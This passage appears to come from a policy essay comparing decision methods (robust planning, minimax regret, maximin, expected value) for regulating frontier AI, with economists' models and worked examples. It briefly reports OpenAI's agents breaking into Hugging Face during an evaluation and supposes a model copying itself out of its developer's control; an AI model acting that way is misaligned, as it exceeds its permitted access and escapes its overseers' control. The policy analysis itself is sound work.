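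The town also needs signposts, which are quantities it monitors, and triggers, which are the levels at which a prepared change takes effect. The obvious signpost is sea level. If the barrier takes 20 years to plan and build, and the sea is rising by 1 cm a year, the council has to start when the rise reaches 60 cm. If the sea is rising by 2 cm a year, it has to start at 40 cm, so it should monitor how fast the sea is rising as well as its level. A disastrous flood would be a poor trigger, because such floods are rare and the first might come too late. The plan should also include responses to good news, and a full reassessment if its main assumptions prove wrong.

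Suppose keeping the barrier site free costs £5 million. Raising the wall now and adding the barrier only if the sea is on course for a 120 cm rise would be worth £5 million, £35 million, £75 million and £185 million in the four futures. This adaptive plan's largest regret is £25 million, compared with £70 million for building the barrier at once and £230 million for relying on the raised wall. In the mildest future, it falls only £5 million short of the £10 million standard. These figures depend on a future council noticing the trigger and finding £90 million in time.

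### Robust planning for AI

Several recent works recommend robust planning for AI, though they mostly adopt its principles without running plans through many simulated futures. The fullest treatment is *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under the direction of human researchers. It concerns forecasts of AI that could do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Since nobody can check those forecasts yet, Sarma and colleagues propose using them the way defence planners use the possibility of a war over Taiwan, which they prepare for even if they consider it unlikely.

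Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments invest first in things that would be useful whether such AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or by some unexpected route. Their examples are technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track capabilities, and forums for international coordination. Strict near-term safety requirements, by contrast, make sense mainly if progress is fast. Sarma and colleagues want decision-makers to state such assumptions openly and revisit them.

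Robust investments are easier to find than robust restrictions. Almost any government would benefit from employees who understand AI, so investing in that expertise makes sense in nearly every future. But that advice does not help Congress decide whether to pass the MONITOR Act, whose approval requirement would be valuable in some futures and a serious mistake in others.

Sarma and colleagues suggest two developments that should make governments reconsider plans based on slow progress: AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, or AI automating more than half of AI research. But they advise against "trip wires" that would start a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional exams and other milestones without causing dramatic policy change, and people often disagree about what a milestone means when it arrives. Haasnoot and colleagues give triggers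 a stronger role, because reaching one starts an action that planners have already prepared. The town can use triggers this way because everyone agrees on what a centimetre of sea level means.

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that organisations should commit themselves much further in advance. AI companies' safety policies already contain triggers, but these are mostly meant to prevent harm from the company's own models. Nobody has agreed who would do what if, for example, a model copied itself out of its developer's control but could not improve itself. Mengesha proposes a public registry of such scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A company might post a bond, which it would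 lose if it failed to act.

Like the Science group's if-then protocols, the registry would not require anyone to agree on how likely a disaster is. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players who did not know where a catastrophic threshold lay contributed too little to avoid it, even when they wanted to cooperate. Companies may resist because fixed triggers limit their freedom, and false alarms would undermine support for the system. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) proposes that regulators treat rules as provisional, have the authority to adapt them, and judge them by their effects on the whole system instead of by whether companies followed procedures. By that standard, audits like those in Illinois would produce only part of the evidence a regulator needs.

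Others concentrate on limiting the damage when something goes wrong. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, another RAND paper, describes four futures in which AI brings large benefits but accidents, misuse and social disruption cost progressively more. In the mildest, the costs are small. In the worst, they far exceed the benefits. Jackson expects AI accidents to become normal, because people are adding unpredictable agents to systems that are already complex and closely connected. He recommends measures at every level of society:

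- Individuals should keep some money where their AI agents cannot reach it.
- Companies should limit what agents may do and how quickly they can act.
- Infrastructure operators should preserve ways to work without AI, and data centres should be able to stop one customer's system without shutting down everyone else's.
- State and local emergency managers should rehearse AI accidents and check that they have the legal authority to respond.
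- National governments should design liability and insurance rules that reward preparation.

Jackson also argues that resilience can be a competitive advantage. In his illustration, a country that adopts advanced AI later than its rival, but has 5 percent lower accident costs, eventually overtakes it. How soon it does so depends on the size of those costs. If AI brings the leader benefits of 100 a year and costs of 98, the leader gains 2 a year. A follower with the same benefits and 5 percent lower costs gains 6.9, so if it starts ten years late, it catches up about four years after starting. If the leader's costs are only 20, the leader gains 80 a year and the follower 81, and catching up takes 800 years. This fits Jackson's view that resilience matters most in the worse futures, and it means the competitive argument is weak in the mildest future.

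Most of these measures would help in all four futures, and many would also help against ordinary cyberattacks, power cuts or disease. But Jackson deliberately leaves out the extremes, including human extinction, and stresses that resilience does not replace prevention. This affects any comparison with stricter rules, such as an approval requirement, which is burdensome in mild futures and might be justified mainly by preventing a catastrophe from which no society could recover. Testing such a requirement only against Jackson's four futures would leave out much of the case for it.

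## The case for weighing probabilities

Regulators can still account for the extreme outcomes that Jackson leaves out by assigning them probabilities. Orthodox decision theorists would have regulators multiply each outcome's estimated probability by its value, add up the results for each rule, and choose the rule with the highest total, or expected value.

Supporters of weighing probabilities accept that the estimates are partly guesswork. They argue that officials have to act anyway, and that whatever officials do makes sense only if some outcomes are more likely than others. Writing the probabilities down lets other people dispute them, and keeps a far-fetched outcome from counting as much as a likely one.

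### Release now, or wait and learn

Suppose a company wants to release a new kind of AI agent. A safe agent would bring benefits worth $100 billion, and a harmful one would cause a net loss of $400 billion. If officials had to decide once and for all, they should allow the release if:

chance of benefit × size of benefit > chance of harm × size of harm

If the chance of harm is 10 percent, the left side is $90 billion and the right side is $40 billion. Release has an expected value of $50 billion, so officials should allow it. The two sides are equal when the chance of harm is 20 percent.

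Officials may also be able to wait a year while testers examine the agent. Suppose the delay would reduce a safe agent's benefits by $10 billion, and the tests catch half of all harmful agents without ever raising a false alarm. Waiting would then bring a 90 percent chance of gaining $90 billion and a 5 percent chance of losing $400 billion to a harmful agent that passed. Its expected value is $61 billion, $11 billion more than releasing at once. Waiting would still be slightly better if the tests caught only a quarter of harmful agents.

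The probabilities do not need to be precise. With these tests, officials should release the agent at once if the chance of harm is below about 5 percent, wait and test if it is between 5 and 31 percent, and refuse permission even after a clean test if it is above 31 percent. An official who estimates 6 percent and a colleague who estimates 30 percent would both vote to wait.

Waiting is useful only if officials can act on bad news when it comes. *Radical Optionality* therefore urges governments to build the capacity to govern AI now, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about it.

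### Learning by waiting

Economists have built several models of this choice. They give different advice mainly because they make different assumptions about how society learns.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give the most cautious advice. In their model, every industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, but nobody knows in advance whether it will. If disaster strikes, some of the industries using the technology cannot switch back, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology has become. The planner learns simply by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes one less likely. An industry should switch when:

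current gain from switching > chance of disaster now × chance of being unable to switch back × loss if that happens

The loss includes all future damage, discounted to today. The planner should therefore start with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage and add others slowly, speeding up once a disaster looks unlikely.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, the chance that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20 percent. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the industries using the new technology cannot switch back. By their formula, the planner's estimate of the chance of a disaster falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without one and about 3 percent after 40. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 percent.

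A better technology should spread more slowly, but only when the damage is larger than what the technology produces. One reason for going slower is that damage grows along with capability. The other is that rapid growth puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay gives up relatively little. When damage is small, faster growth makes faster adoption optimal.

The time to full adoption also depends heavily on the 20 percent starting figure. Acemoglu and Lensman got it by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser disasters. In the slower-growing case, starting from 2 percent in their formula gives full adoption in about 14 years instead of 40. They acknowledge "a huge amount of uncertainty" about these values.

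In the model, private companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. The best remedy is a tax on its use, set separately for each industry to cover the expected damage that companies would otherwise ignore. If officials cannot set a separate tax for each industry, they can still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen.

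### Learning by using

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes one assumption and often reaches the opposite conclusion. In his two-period model, officials can learn about harm only when people use the technology, so wider use in the first period makes them more likely to discover a hidden harm before the second.

Suppose the agent brings benefits of $100 billion in each period and, if it is harmful, also does $500 billion of damage. Officials value the second period 10 percent less than the first. If they could learn nothing, they should refuse permission whenever the chance of harm is above 20 percent, as before. But if everyone uses the agent in the first period, officials will know by the second whether it is harmful, and can withdraw it if so. With that option, release is worthwhile up to a 32 percent chance of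 harm. (The formula printed in Gans's January 2024 draft has a sign reversed, and would give 46 percent.)

If officials cannot withdraw the agent, the chance to learn from its use moves the best policy in Gans's model towards a partial release. Officials who could learn nothing would release the agent to everyone at a 19 percent chance of harm and to nobody at 21 percent. With learning, the best policy is to release it to about 54 percent of users in the first case and 47 percent in the second. A small disagreement about the probability then has only a small effect on the policy.

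Gans compares this with "lab learning", in which officials can discover harm without public use. The table shows how each kind of learning changes the best first step, compared with no learning. "Optimistic" officials would allow release even if they could learn nothing.

| How officials learn | Release can be reversed | Release cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By using | Release faster | Slower if optimistic, faster if mildly pessimistic |
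| In the lab | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

The two assumptions suit different harms. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's argument, gives the examples of misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers. Laboratory tests cannot reveal much about these harms because they depend on how millions of people respond. But other harms can appear during testing, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and it would be reckless to release a model to find out whether it helps people make biological weapons. Gans's case for speed is strongest when a harm appears early and on a scale that society can bear, and when officials can stop it. Officials cannot stop the harm from an open-weight model once it has been released.

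In another paper, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans finds that making companies liable for harm often works better than imposing restrictions in advance, because companies that expect to pay for damage will consider how likely it is when they choose what to build and use.

### When developers are more optimistic than society

Liability works less well if companies underestimate the danger. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a developer whose product may harm people who never chose to use it. Nobody knows how large the harm will be, and the developer expects less harm than the rest of society does.

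Suppose officials think there is a 10 percent chance that an agent will do $500 billion of damage, while its developer thinks the chance is 1 percent. If the developer must pay for all the damage, its expected bill is $50 billion by the officials' estimate but only $5 billion by its own. It will release the agent if it expects to earn more than $5 billion. The developer also could not pay $500 billion, so it would have too little reason for caution even if it agreed with the officials.

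Officials could charge the developer in advance instead. To set the right charge, they would have to know what the developer really believes, because an optimistic developer needs a higher charge to behave as society would like. Developers would then pretend to be more worried than they are.

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a two-stage rule. If the expected harm is small compared with the benefits, officials allow full release immediately. Otherwise, they require a beta test with a limited number of users, then use the results to decide whether to approve or withdraw the product. In the model, this rule gives the best possible outcome even though officials never find out what the developer believes. But if release cannot be reversed, test results come too late to be useful, so officials compare the expected benefits and harms at the start.

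The MONITOR Act's approval requirement resembles the second stage. Guerreiro and colleagues also cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as evidence that developers will sometimes limit a release to learn from it. In their model, a developer does this voluntarily if it bears enough of the possible harm itself, but it chooses a larger test than society would want.

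"Best" in this model means best according to the regulator's beliefs. If the developer's optimism turns out to be justified, the rule will have delayed a useful product for nothing. The model is therefore a good argument for testing if officials have sound reasons for their pessimism, but it cannot show that their reasons are sound.

### A cap on development

In all these models, officials know how evidence will arrive. Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, two economists at MIT, drop that assumption and take the robust planner's approach, looking for policies that work well whatever the developer learns.

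In Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), a developer advances a technology that is either beneficial or harmful, and cannot undo what it has developed. The developer and the regulator start with the same estimate of the odds, but only the developer learns more as development proceeds. Given the same odds, the developer wants to go at least as far as the regulator does. The regulator applies a form of maximin, which means picking the option whose worst outcome is best. Here the worst outcome is the one produced by the most damaging pattern of private learning by the developer.

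The solution is to charge the developer a fixed fee to develop the technology as far as it likes, up to a hard cap. The regulator sets the cap where the combined expected gain to the developer and society is largest, given the starting odds. The fee equals the developer's expected gain from developing up to the cap.

Because the developer faces no further charges, it responds to bad news. If a developer that is keener than society to continue wants to stop, society should want it to stop too. The cap guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Suppose the developer will continue as long as it thinks the technology is at least 60 percent likely to be beneficial, while society would want 90 percent. If mildly reassuring results keep the developer's estimate at 65 percent, it will continue, perhaps for years. Under an ordinary tax on each additional step, society's losses in this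 case can be unlimited. A cap stops development however the developer interprets the results. If the regulator is also learning, it should raise or lower the cap as its own estimate changes.

In *Technology Speed Limits* (June 2026), Koh and Sanguanmoo let the developer learn both by scaling up the technology and by waiting. They recommend an "adaptive speed limit". Officials work out how quickly they would scale the technology themselves, given their own information and probabilities, and that plan becomes the cap. If they would stay at one level this year and move up next year unless bad news arrived, the developer may not exceed that level this year, and next year's cap depends on the news. The developer pays nothing as long as it stays within the limit.

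This policy gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the developer learns and for a wide range of preferences it might have. If the developer knows no more than officials do and goes up to the cap, society gets what it would have got had officials controlled the technology. No policy can guarantee more, because the developer may have no extra information. If the developer goes more slowly, it has probably learned something worrying or wants to wait for news. Because the developer gains more than society from success or suffers less from failure, a delay that benefits it also benefits society.

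The second theorem concerns a political problem. Governments often announce a policy and later have good reason to abandon it, which encourages companies to act in ways that influence the change. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a policy time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, officials could not replace it with one that is never worse and sometimes better. If the number of technology levels is finite, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy that gives the best guarantee. Officials can therefore adopt it without binding themselves in advance. Other policies with the same cap can match the guarantee, but they include payments that might encourage a developer to keep scaling after bad news, and officials would later want to remove those payments.

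The theorems depend on strong assumptions. The technology in the 2026 paper is either good or bad, whereas a real model may help most users and be dangerous to give to a few. The developer and officials also have to start with the same probability, although disagreement about that probability is the problem Guerreiro and colleagues set out to solve. Officials set the cap by maximising expected value, so the cap will be too high if they think harm is unlikely when it is likely. The policy protects society against not knowing what the developer will learn, but officials still need to estimate the probability of harm.

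Enforcement may be harder still. In the model, going over the limit brings an unlimited penalty, and everyone can see how far the technology has scaled. The nearest equivalent in Congress is the power in the draft SAFE AI Act to limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Officials could not use that power without a measure of capability. If they chose METR's time horizons, the figures could be off by a factor of 2.3. Horizons double every four months, so that error would equal about five months of progress in either direction. A cap on computing power would be easier to check, but developers could get round it by training more efficiently. The model also has only one developer, so it does not show what happens if a rival abroad faces no cap.

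Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limit and how to enforce it. A month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they wrote that the 2023 call for a pause in training powerful models looked premature in hindsight, since more powerful systems had "not caused significant harm".

### Do usable probabilities exist?

Every model in this section starts with a probability of harm, but experts disagree widely about how likely the worst outcomes are. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a survey in which roughly half of leading AI researchers put the chance of extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, at 10 percent or more. They also cite a study in which forecasters at the 75th percentile gave estimates about 100 times as high as those at the 25th.

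For the AI agent described earlier, a hundredfold range of estimates might run from 0.5 to 50 percent. People within that range would disagree about whether to release the agent immediately, wait or refuse release. Faster, more accurate tests would make this disagreement matter less. If the delay cost $1 billion instead of $10 billion and the tests caught 90 percent of harmful agents, waiting would be the best choice at any probability between about 0.3 and 71 percent. Officials who cannot agree on a probability could therefore still agree to fund such tests.

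Better information does not always produce agreement. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about risk. Forecasts of timing are also unstable. Between two surveys conducted a year apart, experts' median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047. Wording the question differently can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

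Even if everyone agrees that the chance of disaster is 20 percent, officials learn little from that figure about whether a particular action would change it, as Sarma and colleagues point out. To compare an approval requirement with a reporting duty, officials need to know the chance of disaster under each. Forecasters are seldom asked for that, and officials cannot work it out from a survey that gives only one overall probability.

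Forecasts of AI capabilities are easier to check than forecasts of catastrophe. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also expected too little. Todd's own forecasts were better than most but still too low. He had expected models to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94 percent by September.

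The errors went in both directions. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, was also too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. By July, a preliminary update put it at about 75 percent. At that rate, 12 months of progress in the scenario takes 16 months in reality.

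A forecaster who always errs in the same direction can still be useful. If a bathroom scale always reads five kilograms too low, its owner can add five kilograms. Officials could likewise raise superforecasters' estimates of AI progress and lengthen company leaders' timetables. This is better than ignoring both groups, and it would have helped lawmakers who based a 2025 bill on the capabilities they expected in 2026.

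The correction should be modest, though. Todd's record covers a single period of fast progress. Questions about benchmarks, revenue and software tasks all depend partly on the same trend, so 50 forecasts that missed in the same direction provide much less evidence than 50 independent mistakes. Forecasters also learn from their mistakes, and if superforecasters have already raised their estimates, officials who raise them again will overshoot. Todd's rule for company leaders also leaves a wide range, since an event that takes 18 months instead of six might happen after a new law takes effect. Officials would do better to plan for the whole range than to pick a date in the middle.

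Applying the same correction to estimates of catastrophe would be a bigger step. Nobody can score those estimates yet, and if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about rare events, a good record on other questions would reveal little about them. Faster progress might bring dangerous capabilities sooner, but it might also strengthen defences. The low figure for extinction risk in the 2022 tournament came from superforecasters, the group that has since underestimated AI progress most. This is a reason to trust their figure less, particularly if they thought the risk was low because they expected AI to improve slowly. But some may have expected powerful AI and doubted that it would kill everyone, and the last 18 months give no reason to correct that view.

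## Four AI rules compared under each method

Officials who distrust every estimate of catastrophic risk still have to choose a rule, and their choice will depend partly on the method they use. The example below uses invented numbers.

A legislature is choosing between four rules for frontier AI:

- A: no new rule until researchers have measured harm
- B: disclosure and incident reports
- C: government approval before every release
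- D: disclosure, plus a power to block releases that takes effect when a monitored quantity reaches a set trigger

Analysts have scored each rule from 0 to 100 in four futures. Each score combines safety, useful products and the cost of the rule.

| Rule | Slow progress | Fast and beneficial | Fast, with early warning of harm | Fast, with severe harm and no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 100 | 40 | 0 |
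| B | 88 | 96 | 60 | 10 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| D | 85 | 90 | 80 | 20 |

Rule A does best when AI is harmless, because it doesn't delay useful products. It does badly when AI causes harm, because legislators have not prepared a response. Requiring approval delays good products in every future, but it stops some dangerous models even without a warning. Rule D does slightly worse than Rule B in the two good futures and much better after an early warning.

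A is the strict version of evidence-based policy. Many advocates of evidence-based policy, including the academics who wrote in Science, already support disclosure and incident reporting, so B is closer to their position. B also resembles California's SB 53, and C resembles the MONITOR Act.

A single score works only if legislators have agreed how to weigh a delayed medicine against a prevented attack. Under deep uncertainty they may not have agreed, so choosing a rule in practice is harder than in this example.

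### What each method picks

In the future with no warning, C scores highest, with 60 points, so D's regret there (its shortfall from the best rule) is 40. D's regrets in the other three futures are 5, 10 and 0.

| Method | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | D | Its largest regret is 40, compared with 50 for B and C and 60 for A |
| Maximin | C | Its worst score is 50, compared with 20 for D, 10 for B and 0 for A |
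| Satisficing, standard of 50 | C | It meets the standard in all four futures; B and D do so in three, and A in two |
| Satisficing, standard of 80 | D | It meets the standard in three futures; A and B do so in two, and C in none |

As with the sea wall, the satisficing result depends on the standard. Satisficing favours C for any standard above 20 and up to 50, D for any standard above 60 and up to 80, and A for a standard of 90. Legislators who disagree about the rule could easily have the same disagreement about the standard.

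To calculate expected values, let q be the total chance of the two harmful futures, and assume that the two futures within each pair are equally likely. The averages are then:

A: 95 − 75q

B: 92 − 57q

C: 55 + 10q

D: 87.5 − 37.5q

A has the highest average if q is below about 17 percent, B from there to 23 percent, D from 23 to 68 percent, and C above that. If q is 20 percent, the choice among A, B and D makes little difference on average, because B averages 80.6 and the other two average 80. If q is 50 percent, A averages over 11 points less than D.

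The assumption of equal odds within each pair also matters. If all harm came without warning, C would overtake D at about 45 percent. If fewer than a fifth of the harmful cases came without warning, C would never overtake D. Officials would therefore need to estimate both how likely harm is and how often it would come with a warning.

### One more future, or one more option

Adding a single future can change which rule wins under minimax regret. Suppose an analyst adds a fifth future in which severe harm occurs but the trigger never fires. A scores 0, B and D score 5, and C scores 60. D's largest regret rises from 40 to 55, B's also becomes 55, and C's stays at 50, so C wins. D would still win if it scored more than 10 in this future.

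Adding an option can also change the result. Suppose the four futures stay the same, but the options now include a total ban on frontier AI, which scores 0 in the first three futures and 100 in the last. The ban would not be chosen under any of the methods, at least while the two harmful futures remain equally likely. But it raises the best available score in the last future from 60 to 100. D's largest regret becomes 80, while C's is still 50, so minimax regret now selects C.

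This seems odd, because the legislators have learned nothing new about C or D from the ban. A lobbyist who wants an approval system could also exploit this by proposing a ban, expecting it to fail, just to make D look worse. Maximin, expected value and satisficing with a fixed standard avoid this problem, because they score each rule without comparing it with the others.

Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, give this as a reason to reject regret as the test of a satisfactory plan. They think a good method should not be sensitive to how policies are divided into options, because the division is largely arbitrary. Officials can split one policy into many slightly different versions. They also quote Lempert, Popper and Bankes, who defend regret on the grounds that decision-makers want plans that will not look foolish in retrospect beside the alternatives. That wish is reasonable,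 particularly for a politician, but it makes the result depend on which alternatives people later remember.

### Hidden probabilities

Critics of robust planning say that probabilities return unnoticed when analysts choose the futures and count them.

In the example, with a standard of 60, B, C and D each succeed in three of the four futures. If the analysts divided the fast and beneficial future into two, one with progress mostly in medicine and one with progress mostly in software, and left the scores unchanged, B and D would succeed in four of the five futures and C in three. If they instead divided the last future into a biological attack and a loss of control, C would succeed in four and B and D in three. The results change because each division gives one kind of future twice the weight.

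Counting the futures in which each rule meets the standard is mathematically the same as treating the futures as equally likely and choosing the rule with the best chance of meeting it. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that the operations researchers Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta acknowledged this about their own robustness measure in 1972. The method therefore still relies on probabilities, and there may be no good reason to make them equal. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls the principle behind equal probabilities "essentially arbitrary", because people who know nothing about the odds have no reason to think they are equal.

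Instead of counting futures, a planner could measure a rule's robustness by the range of q over which it has the highest expected value. D has the widest range, from 23 to 68 percent. But this measure treats every value of q as equally credible, and a legislator who is confident that q is below 15 percent has no reason to care how well D does at 60 percent. Averaging over all values of q gives the same ranking as setting q at 50 percent. The statistician Leonard Savage objected more generally that putting probabilities on probabilities produces a single probability.

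Mogensen and Thorstad see a possible way out. If the evidence is too poor to support any exact probability, then none of the candidate estimates is correct, and counting them does not measure how likely each is to be correct. They are unsure how many people this argument will persuade. It also does not help a planner who counts futures, because exactly one future will come true.

Dividing one future in two has no effect on minimax regret or maximin, because neither method counts futures. But the choice of which futures to include matters even more. Leaving a future out treats it as impossible, and including it can let it decide the result, however unlikely it is. A supporter of D who dislikes the fifth future could add a sixth, in which thieves steal dangerous models from the approval office and C scores 0 while the other rules score 60. With all six futures, B and D tie. To decide which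 of the added futures are realistic enough to keep, the analysts would have to make at least a rough judgement about probability.

Robust planning still differs from expected value, because deciding that a future is worth testing requires much less knowledge than deciding that its chance is 7 percent. But planners do make some judgement about likelihood when they choose which futures to test, so the analysis should list the futures they excluded and explain why.

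### Why settle for good enough?

Another objection is that a regulator who wants robustness could replace satisficing, which looks for the rule that is good enough in the most futures, with a search for the rule that is best in the most futures. In the example, the regulator would then choose A, which is best in two futures. C and D are best in one each, and B is never best.

The economist Herbert Simon defended satisficing as a way to save effort. A shopper can take the first apple that is ripe and cheap enough instead of examining every one. But Mogensen and Thorstad observe that this defence does not fit planners who already have all their options in front of them. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) gives a different reason to satisfice, which is that trying to maximise may be self-deceptive when people know too little about the odds.

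Mogensen and Thorstad offer a defence based on voting. They imagine each set of probabilities that the evidence allows as a voter, and futures can be treated as voters too. Choosing the rule that is best in the most futures is then like an election in which everyone votes for one candidate, so similar candidates can split the vote. Suppose officials add a version of A with a small research fund, which scores 91, 99, 40 and 0. The new version is now best under slow progress, and the original A is best only in the fast and beneficial future. Adding a nearly identical rule has removed A's lead, since A, the new version, C and D are now each best in one future.

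Satisficing resembles approval voting, in which voters can support every candidate they find acceptable. With a fixed standard of 80, D still wins, because the new version of A takes no votes from the other rules. The standard has to be fixed because if officials called a rule "good enough" whenever it came within 20 points of the best available, adding an option could again change the result.

A fixed standard also suits catastrophes better than regret does, because regret is zero in any future where every available rule fails equally, even though people would still call that future a disaster. Mogensen and Thorstad admit that their defence is incomplete, since some other way of adding up the votes might be better than both. Their defence also doesn't settle whether the standard should be 50 or 80, and in the example that choice determines whether officials pick approval or a trigger.

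### How often the measures disagree

An invented example can be built to produce disagreement, so evidence from real planning problems is useful. In *Robustness Metrics* (2018), McPhail, Maier and colleagues compared robustness measures on the water supply of southern Adelaide in Australia, the operation of Lake Como in Italy, and flood protection on an imaginary river modelled on part of the Rhine. They checked whether two measures ranked each pair of plans in the same order.

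Maximin and minimax regret agreed on 89 to 98 percent of the pairs for Lake Como and the river, but on only 46 percent for Adelaide. Many of the 72 Adelaide plans met demand in no year of their worst scenario. Maximin scores each plan only by its worst scenario, so these plans tied. In the AI example, the two measures agree on four of the six pairs.

Minimax regret was much closer to a simple average that gave every scenario equal weight, agreeing with it on 89 to 100 percent of the pairs across all three cases. Rule D also ranks first under both methods in the original AI example. A planner who uses minimax regret to avoid stating probabilities will therefore often get the result that equal probabilities would have given.

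When one plan beats another in every scenario, the measures considered here do not reverse their order. The measures can disagree when each plan does better in some scenario, as is the case for every pair of rules in the AI example. McPhail and colleagues suggest matching the measure to the problem. Satisficing suits a firm requirement, such as a city not running out of water, while regret suits planners who also worry about overspending on unneeded infrastructure. Planners should give bad scenarios more weight when the consequences of failure are more serious.

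For frontier AI, this advice makes a technical choice political. Legislators who regard protection against mass casualties as a firm requirement would use a fixed standard, while those who worry equally about lost medicines would look at regret. *How robust is a robust policy?*, which compares five robustness measures on European energy policy, recommends using several. This would at least stop an analyst from quietly choosing the one that gives the preferred answer.

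### Is the method supposed to give an answer?

Robust planners can answer most of these objections by saying that they never promised to compute the right choice. Mogensen and Thorstad quote Lempert and three colleagues, who wrote in 2006 that Robust Decision Making "does not determine the best strategy". It reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for people to consider. Helgeson likewise finds that many of these methods have no recognisable rule for choosing. They mainly help at an earlier stage, when people decide which actions and futures to compare.

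*General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* extends the reply by separating what makes a decision right from how an institution should reach it. Even if the right rule is the one with the highest expected value, officials might do worse by trying to calculate it. A full probability model could require more resources than they have, and it could fit sparse data too closely. A simpler procedure might therefore lead to decisions with higher expected value. On this view, robust planners' use of old rules such as minimax regret is only a minor criticism, because their new contribution is how they build models and search for options.

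In the example, officials who took this advice would compare D with C in each future rather than simply announce that D had won. Replacing D with C loses 25 points under slow progress, 40 in the fast and beneficial future and 10 after an early warning, but gains 40 when harm comes without a warning. The officials might then ask whether faster approvals could reduce the losses. If C scored more than 60 in the fast and beneficial future instead of 50, minimax regret would favour it over D.

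Officials might also design a new rule that keeps D but requires approval for the few models that come close to a dangerous biological ability. If this rule scored 80, 85, 80 and 40, its largest regret would be 20, half of D's. In the future where the trigger never fires, it would still beat C with any score above 10. C would win again if someone added the ban to the list, so regret would still depend on which rules are listed. These scores are invented, and officials would have to find out whether a real rule could achieve them.

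The reply is good, but it doesn't settle the objections. Lempert has also written that robustness and satisficing are "particularly appropriate" standards under deep uncertainty, which is a claim about how people should choose. Mogensen and Thorstad add that any tool for supporting decisions needs some idea of a good decision, or its designers could not know which information to emphasise. A legislator who sees only a chart of regrets has already been steered towards one answer. Implicit probabilities do less damage when officials can see and change them, so the reply is strongest when analysts publish every score and let people rerun the comparison.

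### Robustness and precaution

Robust planning can recommend different rules from the precautionary principle, which broadly says that governments should act against serious possible harms before the evidence is conclusive, though critics sometimes treat the two as the same. A regulator who looked only at harm caused by AI would choose the total ban, which scores 100 in the worst future. A robust planner also counts the benefits the ban gives up in the other futures. C's largest regret, for instance, comes entirely from slowing down beneficial AI.

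Strict precaution also has trouble when both acting and not acting could cause harm. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* (2002) objects that the precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. If any serious possible harm is enough to rule out an action, officials can neither allow a model's release nor block it.

The two approaches sometimes agree. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, built 100 models of the climate and the economy, found the best emissions policy for each, and tested every policy in every model. The policy with the smallest maximum regret fully decarbonised by 2050, nearly 30 years earlier than the policy that did best on average when all the models were treated as equally likely. It cut emissions faster because cutting too little could be much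 worse than cutting too much. The largest regret from emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much was about fifteen times the largest regret from emitting that much too little.

Differences in the list of options or the units may explain part of that 30-year gap, along with the attitude to regret. The policy that was best on average was not among the 100 candidates that Rennels and colleagues ranked by regret. When they chose the candidate with the smallest average regret, the result was almost the same as minimax regret until 2050. With the same list and units, the option with the smallest average regret always has the highest average score.

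Maximin is the decision rule closest to precaution. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls it "a terrible idea" for regulation in general because it is likely to reduce well-being. He defends it under narrow conditions, such as when the worst cases are so bad, and likely enough, that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would support eliminating them anyway.

A score of 0 may be too high for a catastrophe. If legislators count every point short of 100 in the no-warning future ten times, C has the highest expected value whenever q is above about 14 percent, instead of 68 percent, and it also has the smallest maximum regret. People who think the worst outcome is human extinction may therefore choose a different rule from people who imagine an expensive cyberattack, even if they agree on every probability.

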